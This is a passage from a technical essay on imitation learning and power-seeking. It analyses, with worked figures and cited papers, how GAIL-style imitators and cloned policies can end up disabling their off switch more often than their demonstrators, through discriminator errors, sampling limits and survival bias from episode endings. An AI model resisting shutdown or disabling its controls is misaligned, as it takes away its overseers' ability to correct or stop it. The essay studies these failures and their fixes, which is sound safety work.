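The paper proves, though, that the imitator can match the return distribution exactly without remembering the whole history, if it responds to the state, the time and the total score so far. In the server example, this total is the number of servers the machine has, which is exactly what the demonstrator remembers. In practice, the method rounds the total to keep the number of possible values manageable.

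In simulations with 50 small random environments and demonstrators with memory, behavioural cloning had an average error of 0.099 after 20 recorded runs and 0.068 after 10,000. More data helped little because most of the remaining error came from its lack of memory. With the same increase in data, a version that also tracked the running total improved from 0.081 to 0.005. When the demonstrator had no memory, ordinary cloning did slightly better than this version. In environments with 300 states, both versions still had errors of about 0.17 after 10,000 runs, because the data covered too few of the possible situations.

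These methods assume that the designers know which score to match. For power-seeking, they could choose one, such as time in the POWER state, but matching the distribution of that score would not necessarily match the distribution of any other. The paper also shows that, when the environment's behaviour is known, a manageable number of recordings contains enough information to match the return distribution for every possible score, but it offers no practical algorithm for doing so.

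A small Wasserstein distance also guarantees little about rare events. If the distance is at most ε, the average score in the worst fraction α of runs can still differ by up to ε/α, which is 100ε for the worst 1% of runs. Total variation distance is stricter, but making it small requires far more recorded runs. The paper gives a case with S states and H steps in which the average distance is still at least 0.18 after (S−1)^(H−1) − 1 recorded runs. With 11 states and seven steps, that is 999,999 runs. Matching the probabilities of whole runs is at least as hard.

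### The worst runs of GAIL imitators

GAIL's imitators can have greater tail risk, the danger from rare but very bad outcomes, than their demonstrators. *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) compared the two on five simulated control tasks by averaging the scores of each one's worst tenth of runs. The imitator did worse on four of the five. On a reaching task, its worst runs averaged −13.25, compared with −6.34 for the demonstrator. On the humanoid, they averaged about 1,300, compared with 4,590 for the demonstrator. The exception was a two-legged walker, where the imitator averaged about 3,360 and the demonstrator 2,310.

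Each figure comes from 50 runs, so the worst tenth is only five runs and the exact numbers are uncertain. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which probably responded only to the current state. If so, an exact match would have reproduced their worst runs as well as their average ones, and the extra bad runs came from an inexact match rather than from the imitator's lack of memory. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) claims that ordinary imitation cannot guarantee that an imitator does at least as well as its demonstrator on such measures. This is true in general, but not when the imitator exactly matches the occupancy of a stationary demonstrator.

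Santara and colleagues added a penalty for high costs in the worst runs to GAIL's objective. This improved the worst runs on all five tasks, and the imitator did better than the demonstrator on three of them. They aimed to reduce risk regardless of the demonstrator's attitude to it, which might limit power-seeking better than a match would. But *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* criticizes the approach for controlling only one part of the return distribution and for using policies without memory.

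A tail measure can also make the imitator look safer than the people it copied, although all its runs eventually end in the POWER state. In the mixed group, the tenth of demonstrators who spend the most time in the POWER state have an average discounted share of 0.9. The figure for the imitator's top tenth of runs is 0.60, because in many of them it disables the switch a few steps later.

### Many copies

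An imitator that matches its demonstrator in each run can still do far more harm in total, because it can run many more times. Suppose a person disables the switch in one of every 100,000 opportunities and has 100 opportunities in a career. This person has about a 0.1% chance of ever disabling it. A million copies of an exact imitator, with 100 opportunities each, would disable it about 1,000 times.

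Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study this problem for language models that answer very large numbers of queries. If query i produces some behaviour with probability pᵢ, and each query gets one answer, the probability of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

This can approach 1 even when every pᵢ is tiny. The probabilities also vary between queries, and much of the risk often comes from the few highest, which a small test may miss. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries. They fit a curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also applied the method to power-seeking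 actions.

The forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the test, and they assume that later queries come from the same source. Still, they are a practical way to estimate how often a rare behaviour will occur across a whole deployment, which an occupancy match does not determine.

The total risk also depends on whether the copies act independently. Suppose ten copies of the machine in the original shutdown problem each disable their switch with probability 0.1. If one machine in the POWER state is enough to cause harm, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one copy disables its switch. If harm requires most of them, a better measure is the chance that the group spends over half its discounted time in the POWER state, which requires at least six copies to disable their switches.

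| Machines | At least one disables its switch | Over half the group's discounted time in POWER |
|---|---|---|
| One machine | 10% | 10% |
| Ten acting independently | 65% | 0.015% |
| Ten that always make the same choice | 10% | 10% |

Independent copies make an isolated incident much more likely and a joint one very unlikely. If the copies always make the same choice, perhaps because they all respond to the same signal, a joint incident is over 600 times as likely as with independent copies. Each machine's own occupancy measure is the same in every row, so designers cannot tell which case they have by comparing single runs with the demonstrator's. They would have to run the copies together to find out.

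## What discriminator error and limited function classes let through

In practice, training leaves some distance between the imitator's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. If the normalized occupancy measures are at total variation distance ε, the imitator's share of discounted time in the POWER state can exceed the demonstrator's by at most ε, because total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any one set of outcomes, and the state-action pairs in the POWER state are such a set. The imitator's discounted total of steps in that state can therefore exceed the demonstrator's by at most ε/(1−γ).

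In the shutdown problem, an imitator that disables the switch with probability 0.2 is at distance 0.1 and has an excess of 0.09, close to the limit. The limit is less useful for rare behaviour, because it restricts the difference between the imitator's and demonstrator's rates but only loosely restricts their ratio. If a demonstrator disables the switch in one run in 1,000, an imitator at distance 0.009 can disable it in one run in 100.

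### Bounds based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence

GAIL minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a guarantee for GAIL has to start from there. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, prove that the imitator's and demonstrator's expected rewards differ by at most

(2√2 R/(1−γ)) × √JS

where JS is the divergence between their normalized occupancy measures. They assume that the discriminator is perfect and that every reward lies between −R and R. The proof has three steps.

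1. Take the average of the two occupancy measures. Each of them is half as far from this average as they are from each other.
2. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the two KL divergences from that average. A standard inequality puts each KL divergence at no less than twice the squared total variation distance. The distance between the two occupancy measures is therefore at most √(2 JS).
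3. A difference in occupancy can change the expected reward by at most 2R/(1−γ) times the total variation distance.

A reward of 1 per step in the POWER state and 0 elsewhere turns this into a limit on extra power-seeking. The table shows this limit for two imitators, with γ = 0.9. Divergences are in nats (natural-log units), and the last three rows are in discounted steps.

| | Demonstrator 10%, imitator 20% | Demonstrator 0.1%, imitator 1% |
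|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.010 | 0.0021 |
| Excess time in POWER that the bound allows | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Actual excess | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Demonstrator's own time in POWER | 0.9 | 0.009 |

The bound covers every environment and every reward of limited size, so some slack is unavoidable. But the square root makes it loosest when the divergence is small. In the last column, it allows an excess 16 times the actual one and over 140 times the demonstrator's total, so it can't show that power-seeking is still rare in the imitator.

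The same paper gives a weaker bound for behavioural cloning, with 1/(1−γ)² in place of 1/(1−γ). The extra factor matters when a machine has repeated chances to disable its switch. Suppose, in the variant where the machine keeps running with the switch within its reach, that the demonstrator never touches it. A cloned policy that disables the switch with probability 0.01 at each step nearly matches the demonstrator at each decision. But it spends 8% of its discounted time in the POWER state with γ = 0.9, and about 50% with γ = 0.99. An occupancy measure already includes this accumulation, so an imitator within 0.01 of the demonstrator's occupancy measure can't have an excess above 1%. This doesn't make GAIL safer by itself, since a small error in occupancy is harder to achieve than a small error in single decisions.

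### How rare power-seeking looks to a discriminator

Suppose a discriminator must guess whether a single state-action pair came from the demonstrator or the imitator, with both equally likely. The best possible discriminator is right with probability 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is right only 55% of the time for the imitator that doubled the 10% rate, and 50.45% of the time for the imitator that disables the switch in 1% of runs instead of 0.1%.

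A perfect discriminator would still discourage the tenfold increase. Its output for disabling the switch, and for everything in the POWER state, would be 0.001/(0.001 + 0.01), or 0.09. The learned reward would total 7.0 for accepting shutdown and 1.0 for disabling the switch, which would push the imitator strongly toward accepting shutdown.

That output is hard to learn because discriminators usually train on a loss averaged over all pairs. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 has a loss of 0.693, and a perfect one has a loss of 0.691. Learning almost any other visible difference between the two sets of pairs would reduce the loss more. The discriminator also has few examples to learn from. In a batch of 1,000 pairs from each source, about ten of the imitator's pairs and one of the demonstrator's would come from the disabling path, and these counts vary from batch to batch.

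Designers can do much better by looking for the behaviour directly. In 1,000 runs, the imitator would disable the switch about ten times, while an imitator with the demonstrator's true rate would do so about once. The chance of seeing five or more cases is 97% for the first imitator and 0.4% for the second. To use this test, designers need to know what to count and have a good estimate of the demonstrator's rate.

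### What a finite set of recordings contains

That estimate is hard to get, because practice runs are easy to produce in large numbers but demonstrations usually aren't. Suppose the designers record 100 runs of the demonstrator who disables the switch once in 1,000 runs. With probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, the recordings contain no case of disabling, and the estimated rate is zero. Otherwise they contain at least one, and the estimate is at least 1%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

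An imitator that perfectly matches the recordings therefore matches the demonstrator's rate of power-seeking only on average. If ten teams each recorded 100 runs, about nine would produce an imitator that never disables the switch, and about one would produce an imitator ten times as power-seeking as the demonstrator. A team would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and about 25,000 to estimate the rate with a standard error of a fifth of its value.

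Ho and Ermon decided against exact matching because it forbids state-action pairs that are not in the recordings. For the nine teams whose recordings contain no disabling, that ban would be welcome, although it would also forbid restoring a broken switch if nobody had recorded that. GAIL's penalty for unrecorded pairs is much milder. If an imitator disables the switch in 1% of runs and the recordings show no disabling, its divergence from them is about 0.0035, or 0.5% of the maximum.

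When states are continuous, as in most robotics tasks, the divergence from the recordings is uninformative. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, give the example of a bell-shaped distribution and a finite sample from it. The divergence between the two is log 2, the maximum, however large the sample, because the sample consists of isolated points. An imitator with exactly the right behaviour would therefore get the worst possible score, while one that had memorized the recordings would get a perfect one. The bound of Xu, Li and Yu applies to the divergence between the true occupancy measures, which nobody can calculate from recordings in this way.

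Recent theoretical results are more encouraging about how much data rare behaviour requires. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, analyse an algorithm that learns a model of the environment from practice runs and a reward from demonstrations. It needs a number of demonstrations proportional to σ²/ε², where ε is the permitted error in a run's total score and σ² is the variance of that score under the demonstrator. They also prove that no method can do better in general, up to logarithmic factors.

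Suppose the only score is 1 for a run in which the machine disables the switch and 0 otherwise. For the one-in-1,000 demonstrator, σ² is about 0.001, so learning the rate to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 demonstrations, before constants and logarithmic factors. A bound proportional to 1/ε² that ignored the variance would give a million. The lower figure agrees with the simple count and is a reason to think that low rates are learnable if designers collect thousands of demonstrations. More practice can't replace demonstrations, because the learner finds out about the environment from practice but needs demonstrations for evidence of the demonstrator's habits.

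These results have two limits that matter for power-seeking. Li and colleagues assume that their classes of rewards, environment models and policies all contain the true one, so their analysis doesn't cover errors from classes that are too narrow. Their algorithm also outputs a uniform mixture of the policies from all its rounds, each of which maximizes that round's learned reward. In the shutdown problem, each policy would normally either accept shutdown every time or disable its switch every time, and the mixture would match a demonstrator that disables its switch 10% of the time if about a tenth of the policies were the disabling kind. If designers drew one policy at random and installed it on a million machines, there would be about a 10% chance that every machine disabled its switch.

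### Discriminators that cannot express the difference

If a discriminator gives the same output for OFF as for the POWER state, and the same output for accepting as for disabling, every rate of disabling from 0 to 1 looks like a perfect match. The learned reward doesn't favour any of these rates, so something else, such as an entropy bonus, has to determine which one the imitator learns.

A discriminator that can detect only some of the differences between the imitator and the demonstrator still corrects the imitator, but more weakly. Suppose it can distinguish the two actions in ON but not the two absorbing states. Then only the first tenth of the discounted time provides evidence. If the imitator disables the switch half the time, accepting earns 8.5 more total reward than disabling under a discriminator that can distinguish both the actions and the absorbing states. Under the limited discriminator,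 the difference is 0.85, which a much smaller error could reverse.

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, turn this into a general theorem. They use a measure from Arora, Ge and colleagues called the neural network distance, which is the largest difference in average output that any discriminator in a given class can produce between two distributions. If the class contains only constant functions, the distance is always zero, even when the policies have very different values. With a richer class, the theorem implies that, with high probability,

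excess time in POWER ≤ (C/(1−γ)) × (policy-class error + estimation error + training error)

The theorem limits how far an imitator's reward can fall below the demonstrator's. Applying it to a reward of −1 per step in the POWER state gives the limit on excess time there, whose terms each have a separate cause.

- The policy-class error is the smallest distance from the recordings that any available policy can reach.
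- The estimation error comes from having a finite number of recorded pairs. It grows with the discriminator class's ability to fit random labels.
- The training error is how far the trained policy falls short of the best available one. Training may also settle in the wrong place. With an entropy bonus, as Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, prove, the exact match is not a resting point of GAIL's training even with unlimited data.
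- C measures how easily the discriminators can express time in the POWER state. The score has to be a weighted sum of discriminators plus a constant, and C is the smallest possible total size of the weights.

If some discriminator outputs 1 in the POWER state and 0 elsewhere, C is at most 1. If the only informative function in the class outputs just 0.05 more in the POWER state than elsewhere, expressing the score requires a weight of 20, so C is 20 and the bound is twenty times weaker. If no combination of discriminators can express the score, the theorem gives no limit on power-seeking, however small the neural network distance is.

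A larger class can lower C, but it raises the estimation error. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) describes the same conflict for image generators. A class can distinguish all distributions if combinations of its members can approximate any bounded continuous function, but it must be small for success on samples to carry over to the true distribution. In experiments on simulated walking robots, Xu and colleagues got better imitators with a moderate penalty on steep changes in the discriminator's output than with a heavy penalty or none.

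The theorem gives a weak guarantee about rare behaviour. One part of the estimation error depends only on the number of recorded pairs. With 10,000 pairs, discriminator outputs between −1 and 1, and 95% confidence, it is 0.23. Even with C equal to 1 and every other error zero, the imitator's share of time in the POWER state could exceed the demonstrator's by 23 percentage points without violating the bound. Reducing this term to 0.001 would take about 530 million pairs. These are worst-case figures and actual errors may be far smaller, but a designer who relied on the theorem alone could not rule out a large increase.

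*Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Moulin, Neu and Viano, 2025) studies a learner that can compare its behaviour with the demonstrator's only on features its designers chose in advance. For example, it might see a car's movements in a video but not what the driver did. The paper's algorithm provably does nearly as well as the demonstrator if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the square of the largest weights allowed.

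For power-seeking, the guarantee therefore depends on what the features record. If one of them records whether the off switch works, the learner can match the time spent with a disabled switch. If the only relevant feature changes by 0.05 when the switch stops working, the weight rises from 1 to 20 and the number of demonstrations needed rises 400-fold. Features that record only how well the machine does its job might not reflect the difference. This is a reason to include the state of the off switch, the machine's permissions and its resources in the discriminator's inputs, even when they seem irrelevant to the task.

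Even a sensitive discriminator class can miss a lack of variety. Arora and colleagues show that a network that only reproduces a moderate number of stored examples can pass every discriminator of a given size, even though the true distribution is far more varied. The number of examples required grows roughly in proportion to the discriminator's parameter count. An imitator could similarly reproduce the demonstrator's common behaviour but lose some of its rarer behaviour, which might include attempts to keep power or unusual ways of giving it up.

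### Policies that cannot separate two situations

Limits on the policy can make an imitator seek power in situations where the demonstrator doesn't. Suppose the machine now faces two kinds of shutdown. Nine in ten are routine. In the tenth, a technician is repairing the switch and has asked the machine to disable it. The demonstrator always disables the switch during repairs and never otherwise. It still disables the switch in 10% of shutdowns, but always harmlessly.

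If the imitator's policy receives no information about which kind of shutdown it faces, it must use the same probability for both. The result then depends on the training method and the discriminator's inputs.

| | Disables in routine shutdowns | Disables during repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0% | 100% |
| Behavioural cloning | 10% | 10% |
| GAIL, discriminator knows the kind of shutdown | 0.2% | 0.2% |
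| GAIL, discriminator does not know it | 10% | 10% |

Behavioural cloning fits the average of the demonstrator's choices, so nine tenths of its disabling happens in routine shutdowns, where the demonstrator did none. GAIL gives the same result if its discriminator's input also omits the kind of shutdown, as with the recordings that left out how the operators looked.

When the discriminator does have this information, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is lowest if the imitator disables the switch about 0.2% of the time, because disabling it in the common situation increases the divergence more than failing to disable it in the rare one. This is safer here, but less useful to the technician. If nine shutdowns in ten were repairs instead, the rate would be 99.8%, and the imitator would disable the switch in almost every routine shutdown as well.

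More demonstrations can't fix this, because the error comes from the policy's inputs. Xu and colleagues include such errors in their policy-class term but leave a closer study of the policy's limits to later work. Comparing the imitator's and demonstrator's rates of power-seeking in each situation that people would treat differently is a practical check, since the overall rate can be right even when the rate in every situation is wrong.

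### Irrelevant features

A discriminator can also represent too much. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) found that GAIL's discriminator often separates demonstrator from imitator by details unrelated to behaviour. The experiments used simulated robot arms trained from camera images and 100 human demonstrations of each task. As the imitator improves, its behaviour provides fewer clues, so the discriminator relies more on whatever else differs.

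In one task, the arm had to lift a red block while two other blocks lay nearby. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. It gave those demonstrations scores close to 1, but it mistook 25 new demonstrations by the same people for the imitator's work. When its practice runs began with block positions from the demonstrations, the imitator did much better, which confirms that the positions had been part of the problem.

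Their remedy uses the first few images of each run, taken before the arm has done anything. If the discriminator can tell the demonstrator's early images from the imitator's, it must be using irrelevant details, and training pushes it to unlearn them. On the task with extra blocks, this raised the best score from about 30 to about 180 out of 200. The remedy works when designers can find images that differ only in irrelevant ways. The state of an off switch could easily look irrelevant in early images, so a careless choice of images might train the discriminator to ignore it.

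A memorizing discriminator would give the shutdown imitator a learned reward near zero for both accepting and disabling, so the demonstrator's rate would have no influence on training. But irrelevant features can also make the reward favour one choice over the other. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that they can draw the imitator's occupancy towards states that don't correspond to meaningful behaviour.

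For example, suppose people recorded the demonstrations in a brighter room than the one used for practice, and the machine's lamps stay lit in the POWER state. A discriminator that associates brightness with the demonstrator might output 0.55 there and 0.5 in OFF. The difference adds about 0.1 to the reward per step and 0.95 over a run, which outweighs the 0.85 advantage that the partly blind discriminator gives to accepting. Later discriminators would be trained on more bright images from the imitator and might correct the error, but a designer who checked only the discriminator's accuracy would not notice it.

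### Whether the errors lean towards power

The bounds depend only on the size of the error, so they don't show whether it raises or lowers power-seeking. Several of the errors have no general tendency to raise it. Finite recordings give the right rate on average, though most small samples understate power-seeking when it is rare. A policy that can't distinguish two situations moves towards whatever the demonstrator does more often. The effect of an irrelevant feature depends on where it happens to occur.

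When the demonstrator rarely seeks power, however, there is more room for the imitator's rate to be too high than too low. If the demonstrator's rate is 0.1%, the imitator's can be at most 0.1 percentage points lower, but it can be a full point higher and still be a close match. Errors of equal size therefore have unequal consequences, even if the training process does not favor either direction.

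The environment can also bias the outcome toward power. In the variant where the machine keeps running, any error that makes disabling the switch possible eventually leaves the machine in the POWER state permanently. The original shutdown problem lacks this asymmetry because OFF is also permanent.

Reward maximization is the most plausible source of a systematic bias toward disabling the switch. If the discriminator's errors for the five permanent options are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, the highest of the four errors in the POWER state averages about 0.1, while the single error in OFF averages zero. A learner that finds and repeats the best action in the POWER state would therefore overvalue disabling the switch by about 0.9 over a run. An imitator that kept choosing evenly among the four options would gain nothing from these errors on average.

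But independent errors are an extreme assumption. The four actions leave the machine in the same state, so a discriminator would probably misjudge them in similar ways. If their errors were identical, the POWER state would have the higher score only half the time, instead of four fifths. The size of any bias toward high-power states depends on whether those states offer options that look different to the discriminator.

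Designers could measure whether imitators' errors lean towards power by training many imitators of a demonstrator that disables the switch half the time, which leaves equal room for error on both sides. If clearly more than half of the imitators disabled the switch more often than the demonstrator, the errors would lean towards power in that environment. If the number of options causes the lean, repeating the experiment with one action in the POWER state and four in OFF should reverse it.

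## How episode endings and discounting can reward staying switched on

Training can push a machine to stay switched on even when the discriminator makes no errors. In the shutdown problem described so far, a machine that accepts shutdown keeps earning learned reward for every step in OFF. But reinforcement learning software usually treats shutdown as the end of the episode and gives zero reward afterwards. GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the machine can earn more by keeping the episode going.

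*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) described this bias and proposed a correction. It compares the bias to a survival bonus, which some simulated robotics tasks give for every step the robot stays running. A designer who writes a reward by hand can choose its sign to suit how episodes end, but in GAIL the choice of reward formula fixes the sign before training starts.

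### A loop that earns more than the demonstration

In Kostrikov and colleagues' example, an agent starts in state s₁ and moves to s₂. From there it can go to the goal, which ends the episode, or return to s₁. The demonstrator reaches the goal in two steps. Suppose the imitator goes back once before finishing, and so takes four steps.

1. The move from s₁ to s₂ makes up half of the demonstrator's state-action pairs and half of the imitator's, so D is 1/2.
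2. The move to the goal makes up half of the demonstrator's pairs but only a quarter of the imitator's, so D is 2/3.
3. The demonstrator never goes back to s₁, so D is 0 for that step, and the reward is also 0.
4. Going back earns the reward for the first move a second time but delays the reward for reaching the goal by two steps. This loses reward overall only if the first move's reward is less than (1−γ²)/γ times the goal move's reward.

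With γ = 0.99, that factor is about 0.02. Kostrikov and colleagues give the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. In natural logarithms they are 0.69 and 1.10. In either base the first is 63% of the second, far above 2%, so looping earns more reward. The imitator's run earns 2.44 in total, compared with 1.78 for the demonstrator's.

The loop can also earn more reward than the demonstrator's run at an exact match, where both demonstrated moves have D = 1/2 and earn log 2. Assume that the step back still earns nothing. In units of log 2, going back once adds γ² + γ³ to the total and removes γ, so the loop earns more whenever γ + γ² exceeds 1, or γ is above 0.618. The threshold is the same if the imitator loops forever. With γ = 0.99, an endless loop earns 34.8, compared with 1.38 for the demonstrator's run.

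Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, derived the 0.618 threshold for demonstrations of any length. They assumed an idealized discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the demonstrator's action in each state and no reward for any other. Designers usually set γ close to 1, so nearly all practical systems are above the threshold.

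### The survival bonus in the shutdown problem

Suppose the imitator already matches the demonstrator exactly in the shutdown problem, but the software ends the episode when the machine enters OFF. Accepting shutdown earns a single reward of 0.69. Disabling the switch earns 0.69 at every step, for a total of 6.93. The next policy update therefore makes the imitator more likely than the demonstrator to disable the switch.

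The discriminator then adapts, lowering the reward in the POWER state as the machine disables the switch more often. If the probability of disabling is p, and the discriminator weights each step by γᵗ without rescaling the totals, the two choices earn the same when

log(1 + 0.9/(1−p)) = 10 log(1 + 0.1/p)

The solution is p ≈ 0.69, so the machine settles at disabling the switch in about 69% of its runs, not 10%. Many implementations train the discriminator on equal numbers of pairs from each source. Rescaling the weights to equal totals makes the result worse, with a balance near 94%.

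The log D variant has the opposite bias. Its reward is negative at every step, which favors ending the episode early. The table compares the formulas, with γ = 0.9 and no rescaling.

| Learned reward | Accepting, at an exact match | Disabling, at an exact match | Rate of disabling at which the two balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), episode ends in OFF | 0.69 | 6.93 | 69% |
| log D, episode ends in OFF | −0.69 | −6.93 | 0.8% |
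| log D − log(1 − D), episode ends in OFF | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| −log(1 − D), with a learned reward for OFF | 6.93 | 6.93 | 10% |

The last row uses Kostrikov and colleagues' correction. Whenever a run reaches a true ending, the software adds a step into an absorbing state and another step from that state to itself. An extra input marks the state, and all the other inputs are set to zero. The discriminator can then learn whether the demonstrator tends to end up there, and the imitator earns the resulting reward at every step from then on. In the shutdown problem, this puts OFF back into the occupancy table. If the machine has drifted to disabling the switch 69% of the time, accepting shutdown now earns about 13.6 and disabling the switch about 1.4, which brings the rate back towards 10%.

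The theorem about exact matches still holds, but leaving OFF out of the discriminator's data changes the training objective, so training no longer converges to an exact match.

### Early experiments on the bias

Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong the survival bonus can be by training a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, without demonstrations. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the robot received a positive reward of −log(0.5) at each step until it got into a bad position and the episode ended. It learned to keep going and scored around 1,000, which was about a third of the demonstrator's score and better than behavioural cloning.

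The bonus did harm in tasks that the demonstrators finished quickly. People used a virtual reality headset to record 600 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another. With the reward −log(1 − D), the imitator completely failed to learn from these demonstrations until a correction for episode endings was added, after which it learned quickly.

Jena and colleagues tested the formulas in five small grid worlds. In Empty, the agent only has to walk to a goal, and in DoorKey it also has to unlock a door. In the other three worlds, episodes can end in failure as well as success. In GoToDoor, for example, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. The agents learned from 1,000 demonstrations, and each figure below comes from three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

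| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.69 every step, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| −0.69 every step, no demonstrations | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned reward for the absorbing state | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

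When the reward was −log(1 − D), the agents nearly always kept moving until the time limit. With a constant negative reward and no demonstrations, they solved the Empty task every time, because reaching the goal was the only way to stop losing reward. Success in a task like this is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned anything from its demonstrator.

The correction for endings did badly in GoToDoor. Jena and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single absorbing state for every ending, which lets the agent earn its reward for opening any door. The same thing could happen to the machine in the shutdown problem if its recordings stopped both when it shut down and when it disabled the switch. A discriminator given one absorbing state for both endings could distinguish them only by the step before. Designers can avoid this by giving each kind of ending its own absorbing state.

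The direction of the bias can even differ between implementations of the same algorithm. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two three-state tests in which an agent can end the episode early or continue to a limit of ten steps. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL prolonged the episode in both tests, so they matched the demonstrator in the first and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation ended the episode early in both.

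### How common the problem is

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought. The study compared eight reward formulas on six simulated control tasks. With five demonstrations, imitators trained with −log(1 − D) reached at least 91% of the demonstrator's score on every task. Those trained with log D did well only on HalfCheetah and Reacher and scored near zero on the other four tasks.

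These results are more consistent with the bias than evidence against it. In the four tasks where log D failed, episodes end early if the robot falls, so a reward for keeping the episode going also encourages good behaviour. HalfCheetah and Reacher have fixed-length episodes, so the sign of the reward matters much less. None of the six tasks requires the agent to finish early, and −log(1 − D) would do badly in a task that did.

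Wang's results are a bigger problem for log D − log(1 − D), which has no bias at an exact match but scored near zero on three walking and hopping tasks in the main comparison. The likely reason, according to Kostrikov and colleagues, is that the discriminator can easily distinguish the imitator's behaviour from the demonstrator's early in training. Most rewards are then negative, so the imitator learns to end its episodes, which steers training away from the match.

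The largest study of these choices supports correcting for endings. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, episode length varies and longer episodes go with better behaviour. On those five, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when there was no absorbing state. Adding one removed the advantage, so much of it had come from the sign of the reward. They call the absorbing state crucial where episode length varies.

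Orsini and colleagues also found a mismatch that no reward formula can remove. In two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, the human demonstrators decided when they had finished, but the imitator's episodes always lasted 200 steps. The researchers note that matching the human state distribution exactly may therefore be impossible. An imitator that cannot stop when its demonstrator would have stopped must spend the remaining steps in some states, and the demonstrations give it little guidance about which.

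### Endings in current software and recent papers

The open-source library `imitation` stops with an error by default if GAIL or AIRL encounters episodes of different lengths. Its documentation recommends testing in environments with a fixed episode length, because the rule for ending an episode reveals information about the true reward. According to the documentation, adding an absorbing state doesn't remove this information but only lets all algorithms exploit it equally. Users can turn off the check with a single setting, but the documentation warns them to read about the problem first.

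A correction for endings also has to distinguish real endings from interruptions. *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for the widely used environment library Gymnasium, separates termination, where the task itself ends, from truncation, where something outside the task stops the run. If a programmer treated truncation as termination in the shutdown problem, a run that hit the time limit in the POWER state would lead to the same absorbing state as a completed shutdown. The machine could then earn the learned reward for shutting down by staying on until the time limit.

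Recent papers still differ in which signs their reward formulas allow. *TAD* (October 2026) trains robots with log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative, and cites Kostrikov and colleagues' work on reward bias. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) trains walking robots with an imitation reward between 0 and 1, but adds a separate task reward with penalties. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) still gives −log(1 − D) as GAIL's reward and describes a method that caps it to prevent extreme values. The cap limits the survival bonus, but the reward still can't be negative.

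Some methods shift the reward to suit the task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) notes that agents with positive rewards may "stay alive" and never finish a manipulation task. To fix this, it describes subtracting the largest possible reward at every step, so that the shifted reward is always negative. In the shutdown problem, such a shift would favour accepting shutdown. It could be dangerous in a task where the quickest way to end the episode is an accident.

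*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) shifts the reward in the other direction. Its discriminator usually recognizes simulated driving, which makes the average reward negative and weakens the incentive to avoid collisions that end the episode. The paper therefore adds an adjustable amount to the reward at each step to keep the average at a chosen target. This suits driving, where the ending to avoid is a crash. In the shutdown problem, however, adding just 0.1 per step at an exact match would give accepting shutdown a return of 0.1 and disabling it a return of 1.0, which recreates the survival bonus.

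Other methods correct the treatment of endings directly. In *LS-IQ*, Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) report that imitation methods that learn long-term values without a separate reward function also often mishandle absorbing states. Their corrected method did best in environments with such states. *RAPID* (2025) uses it for fast drone flight, where episodes often end in a collision or at the goal.

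*Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds a related error in goal-reaching reinforcement learning without imitation. When failure ends an episode, the steps that would have followed are missing from the occupancy measure, and the learner overestimates how good its actions are. The paper's method restores the missing occupancy. In the shutdown problem, leaving out OFF reduces the demonstrator's total occupancy from 10 to 1.9, while the total for a machine that always disables the switch stays at 10.

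### Late behaviour under discounting

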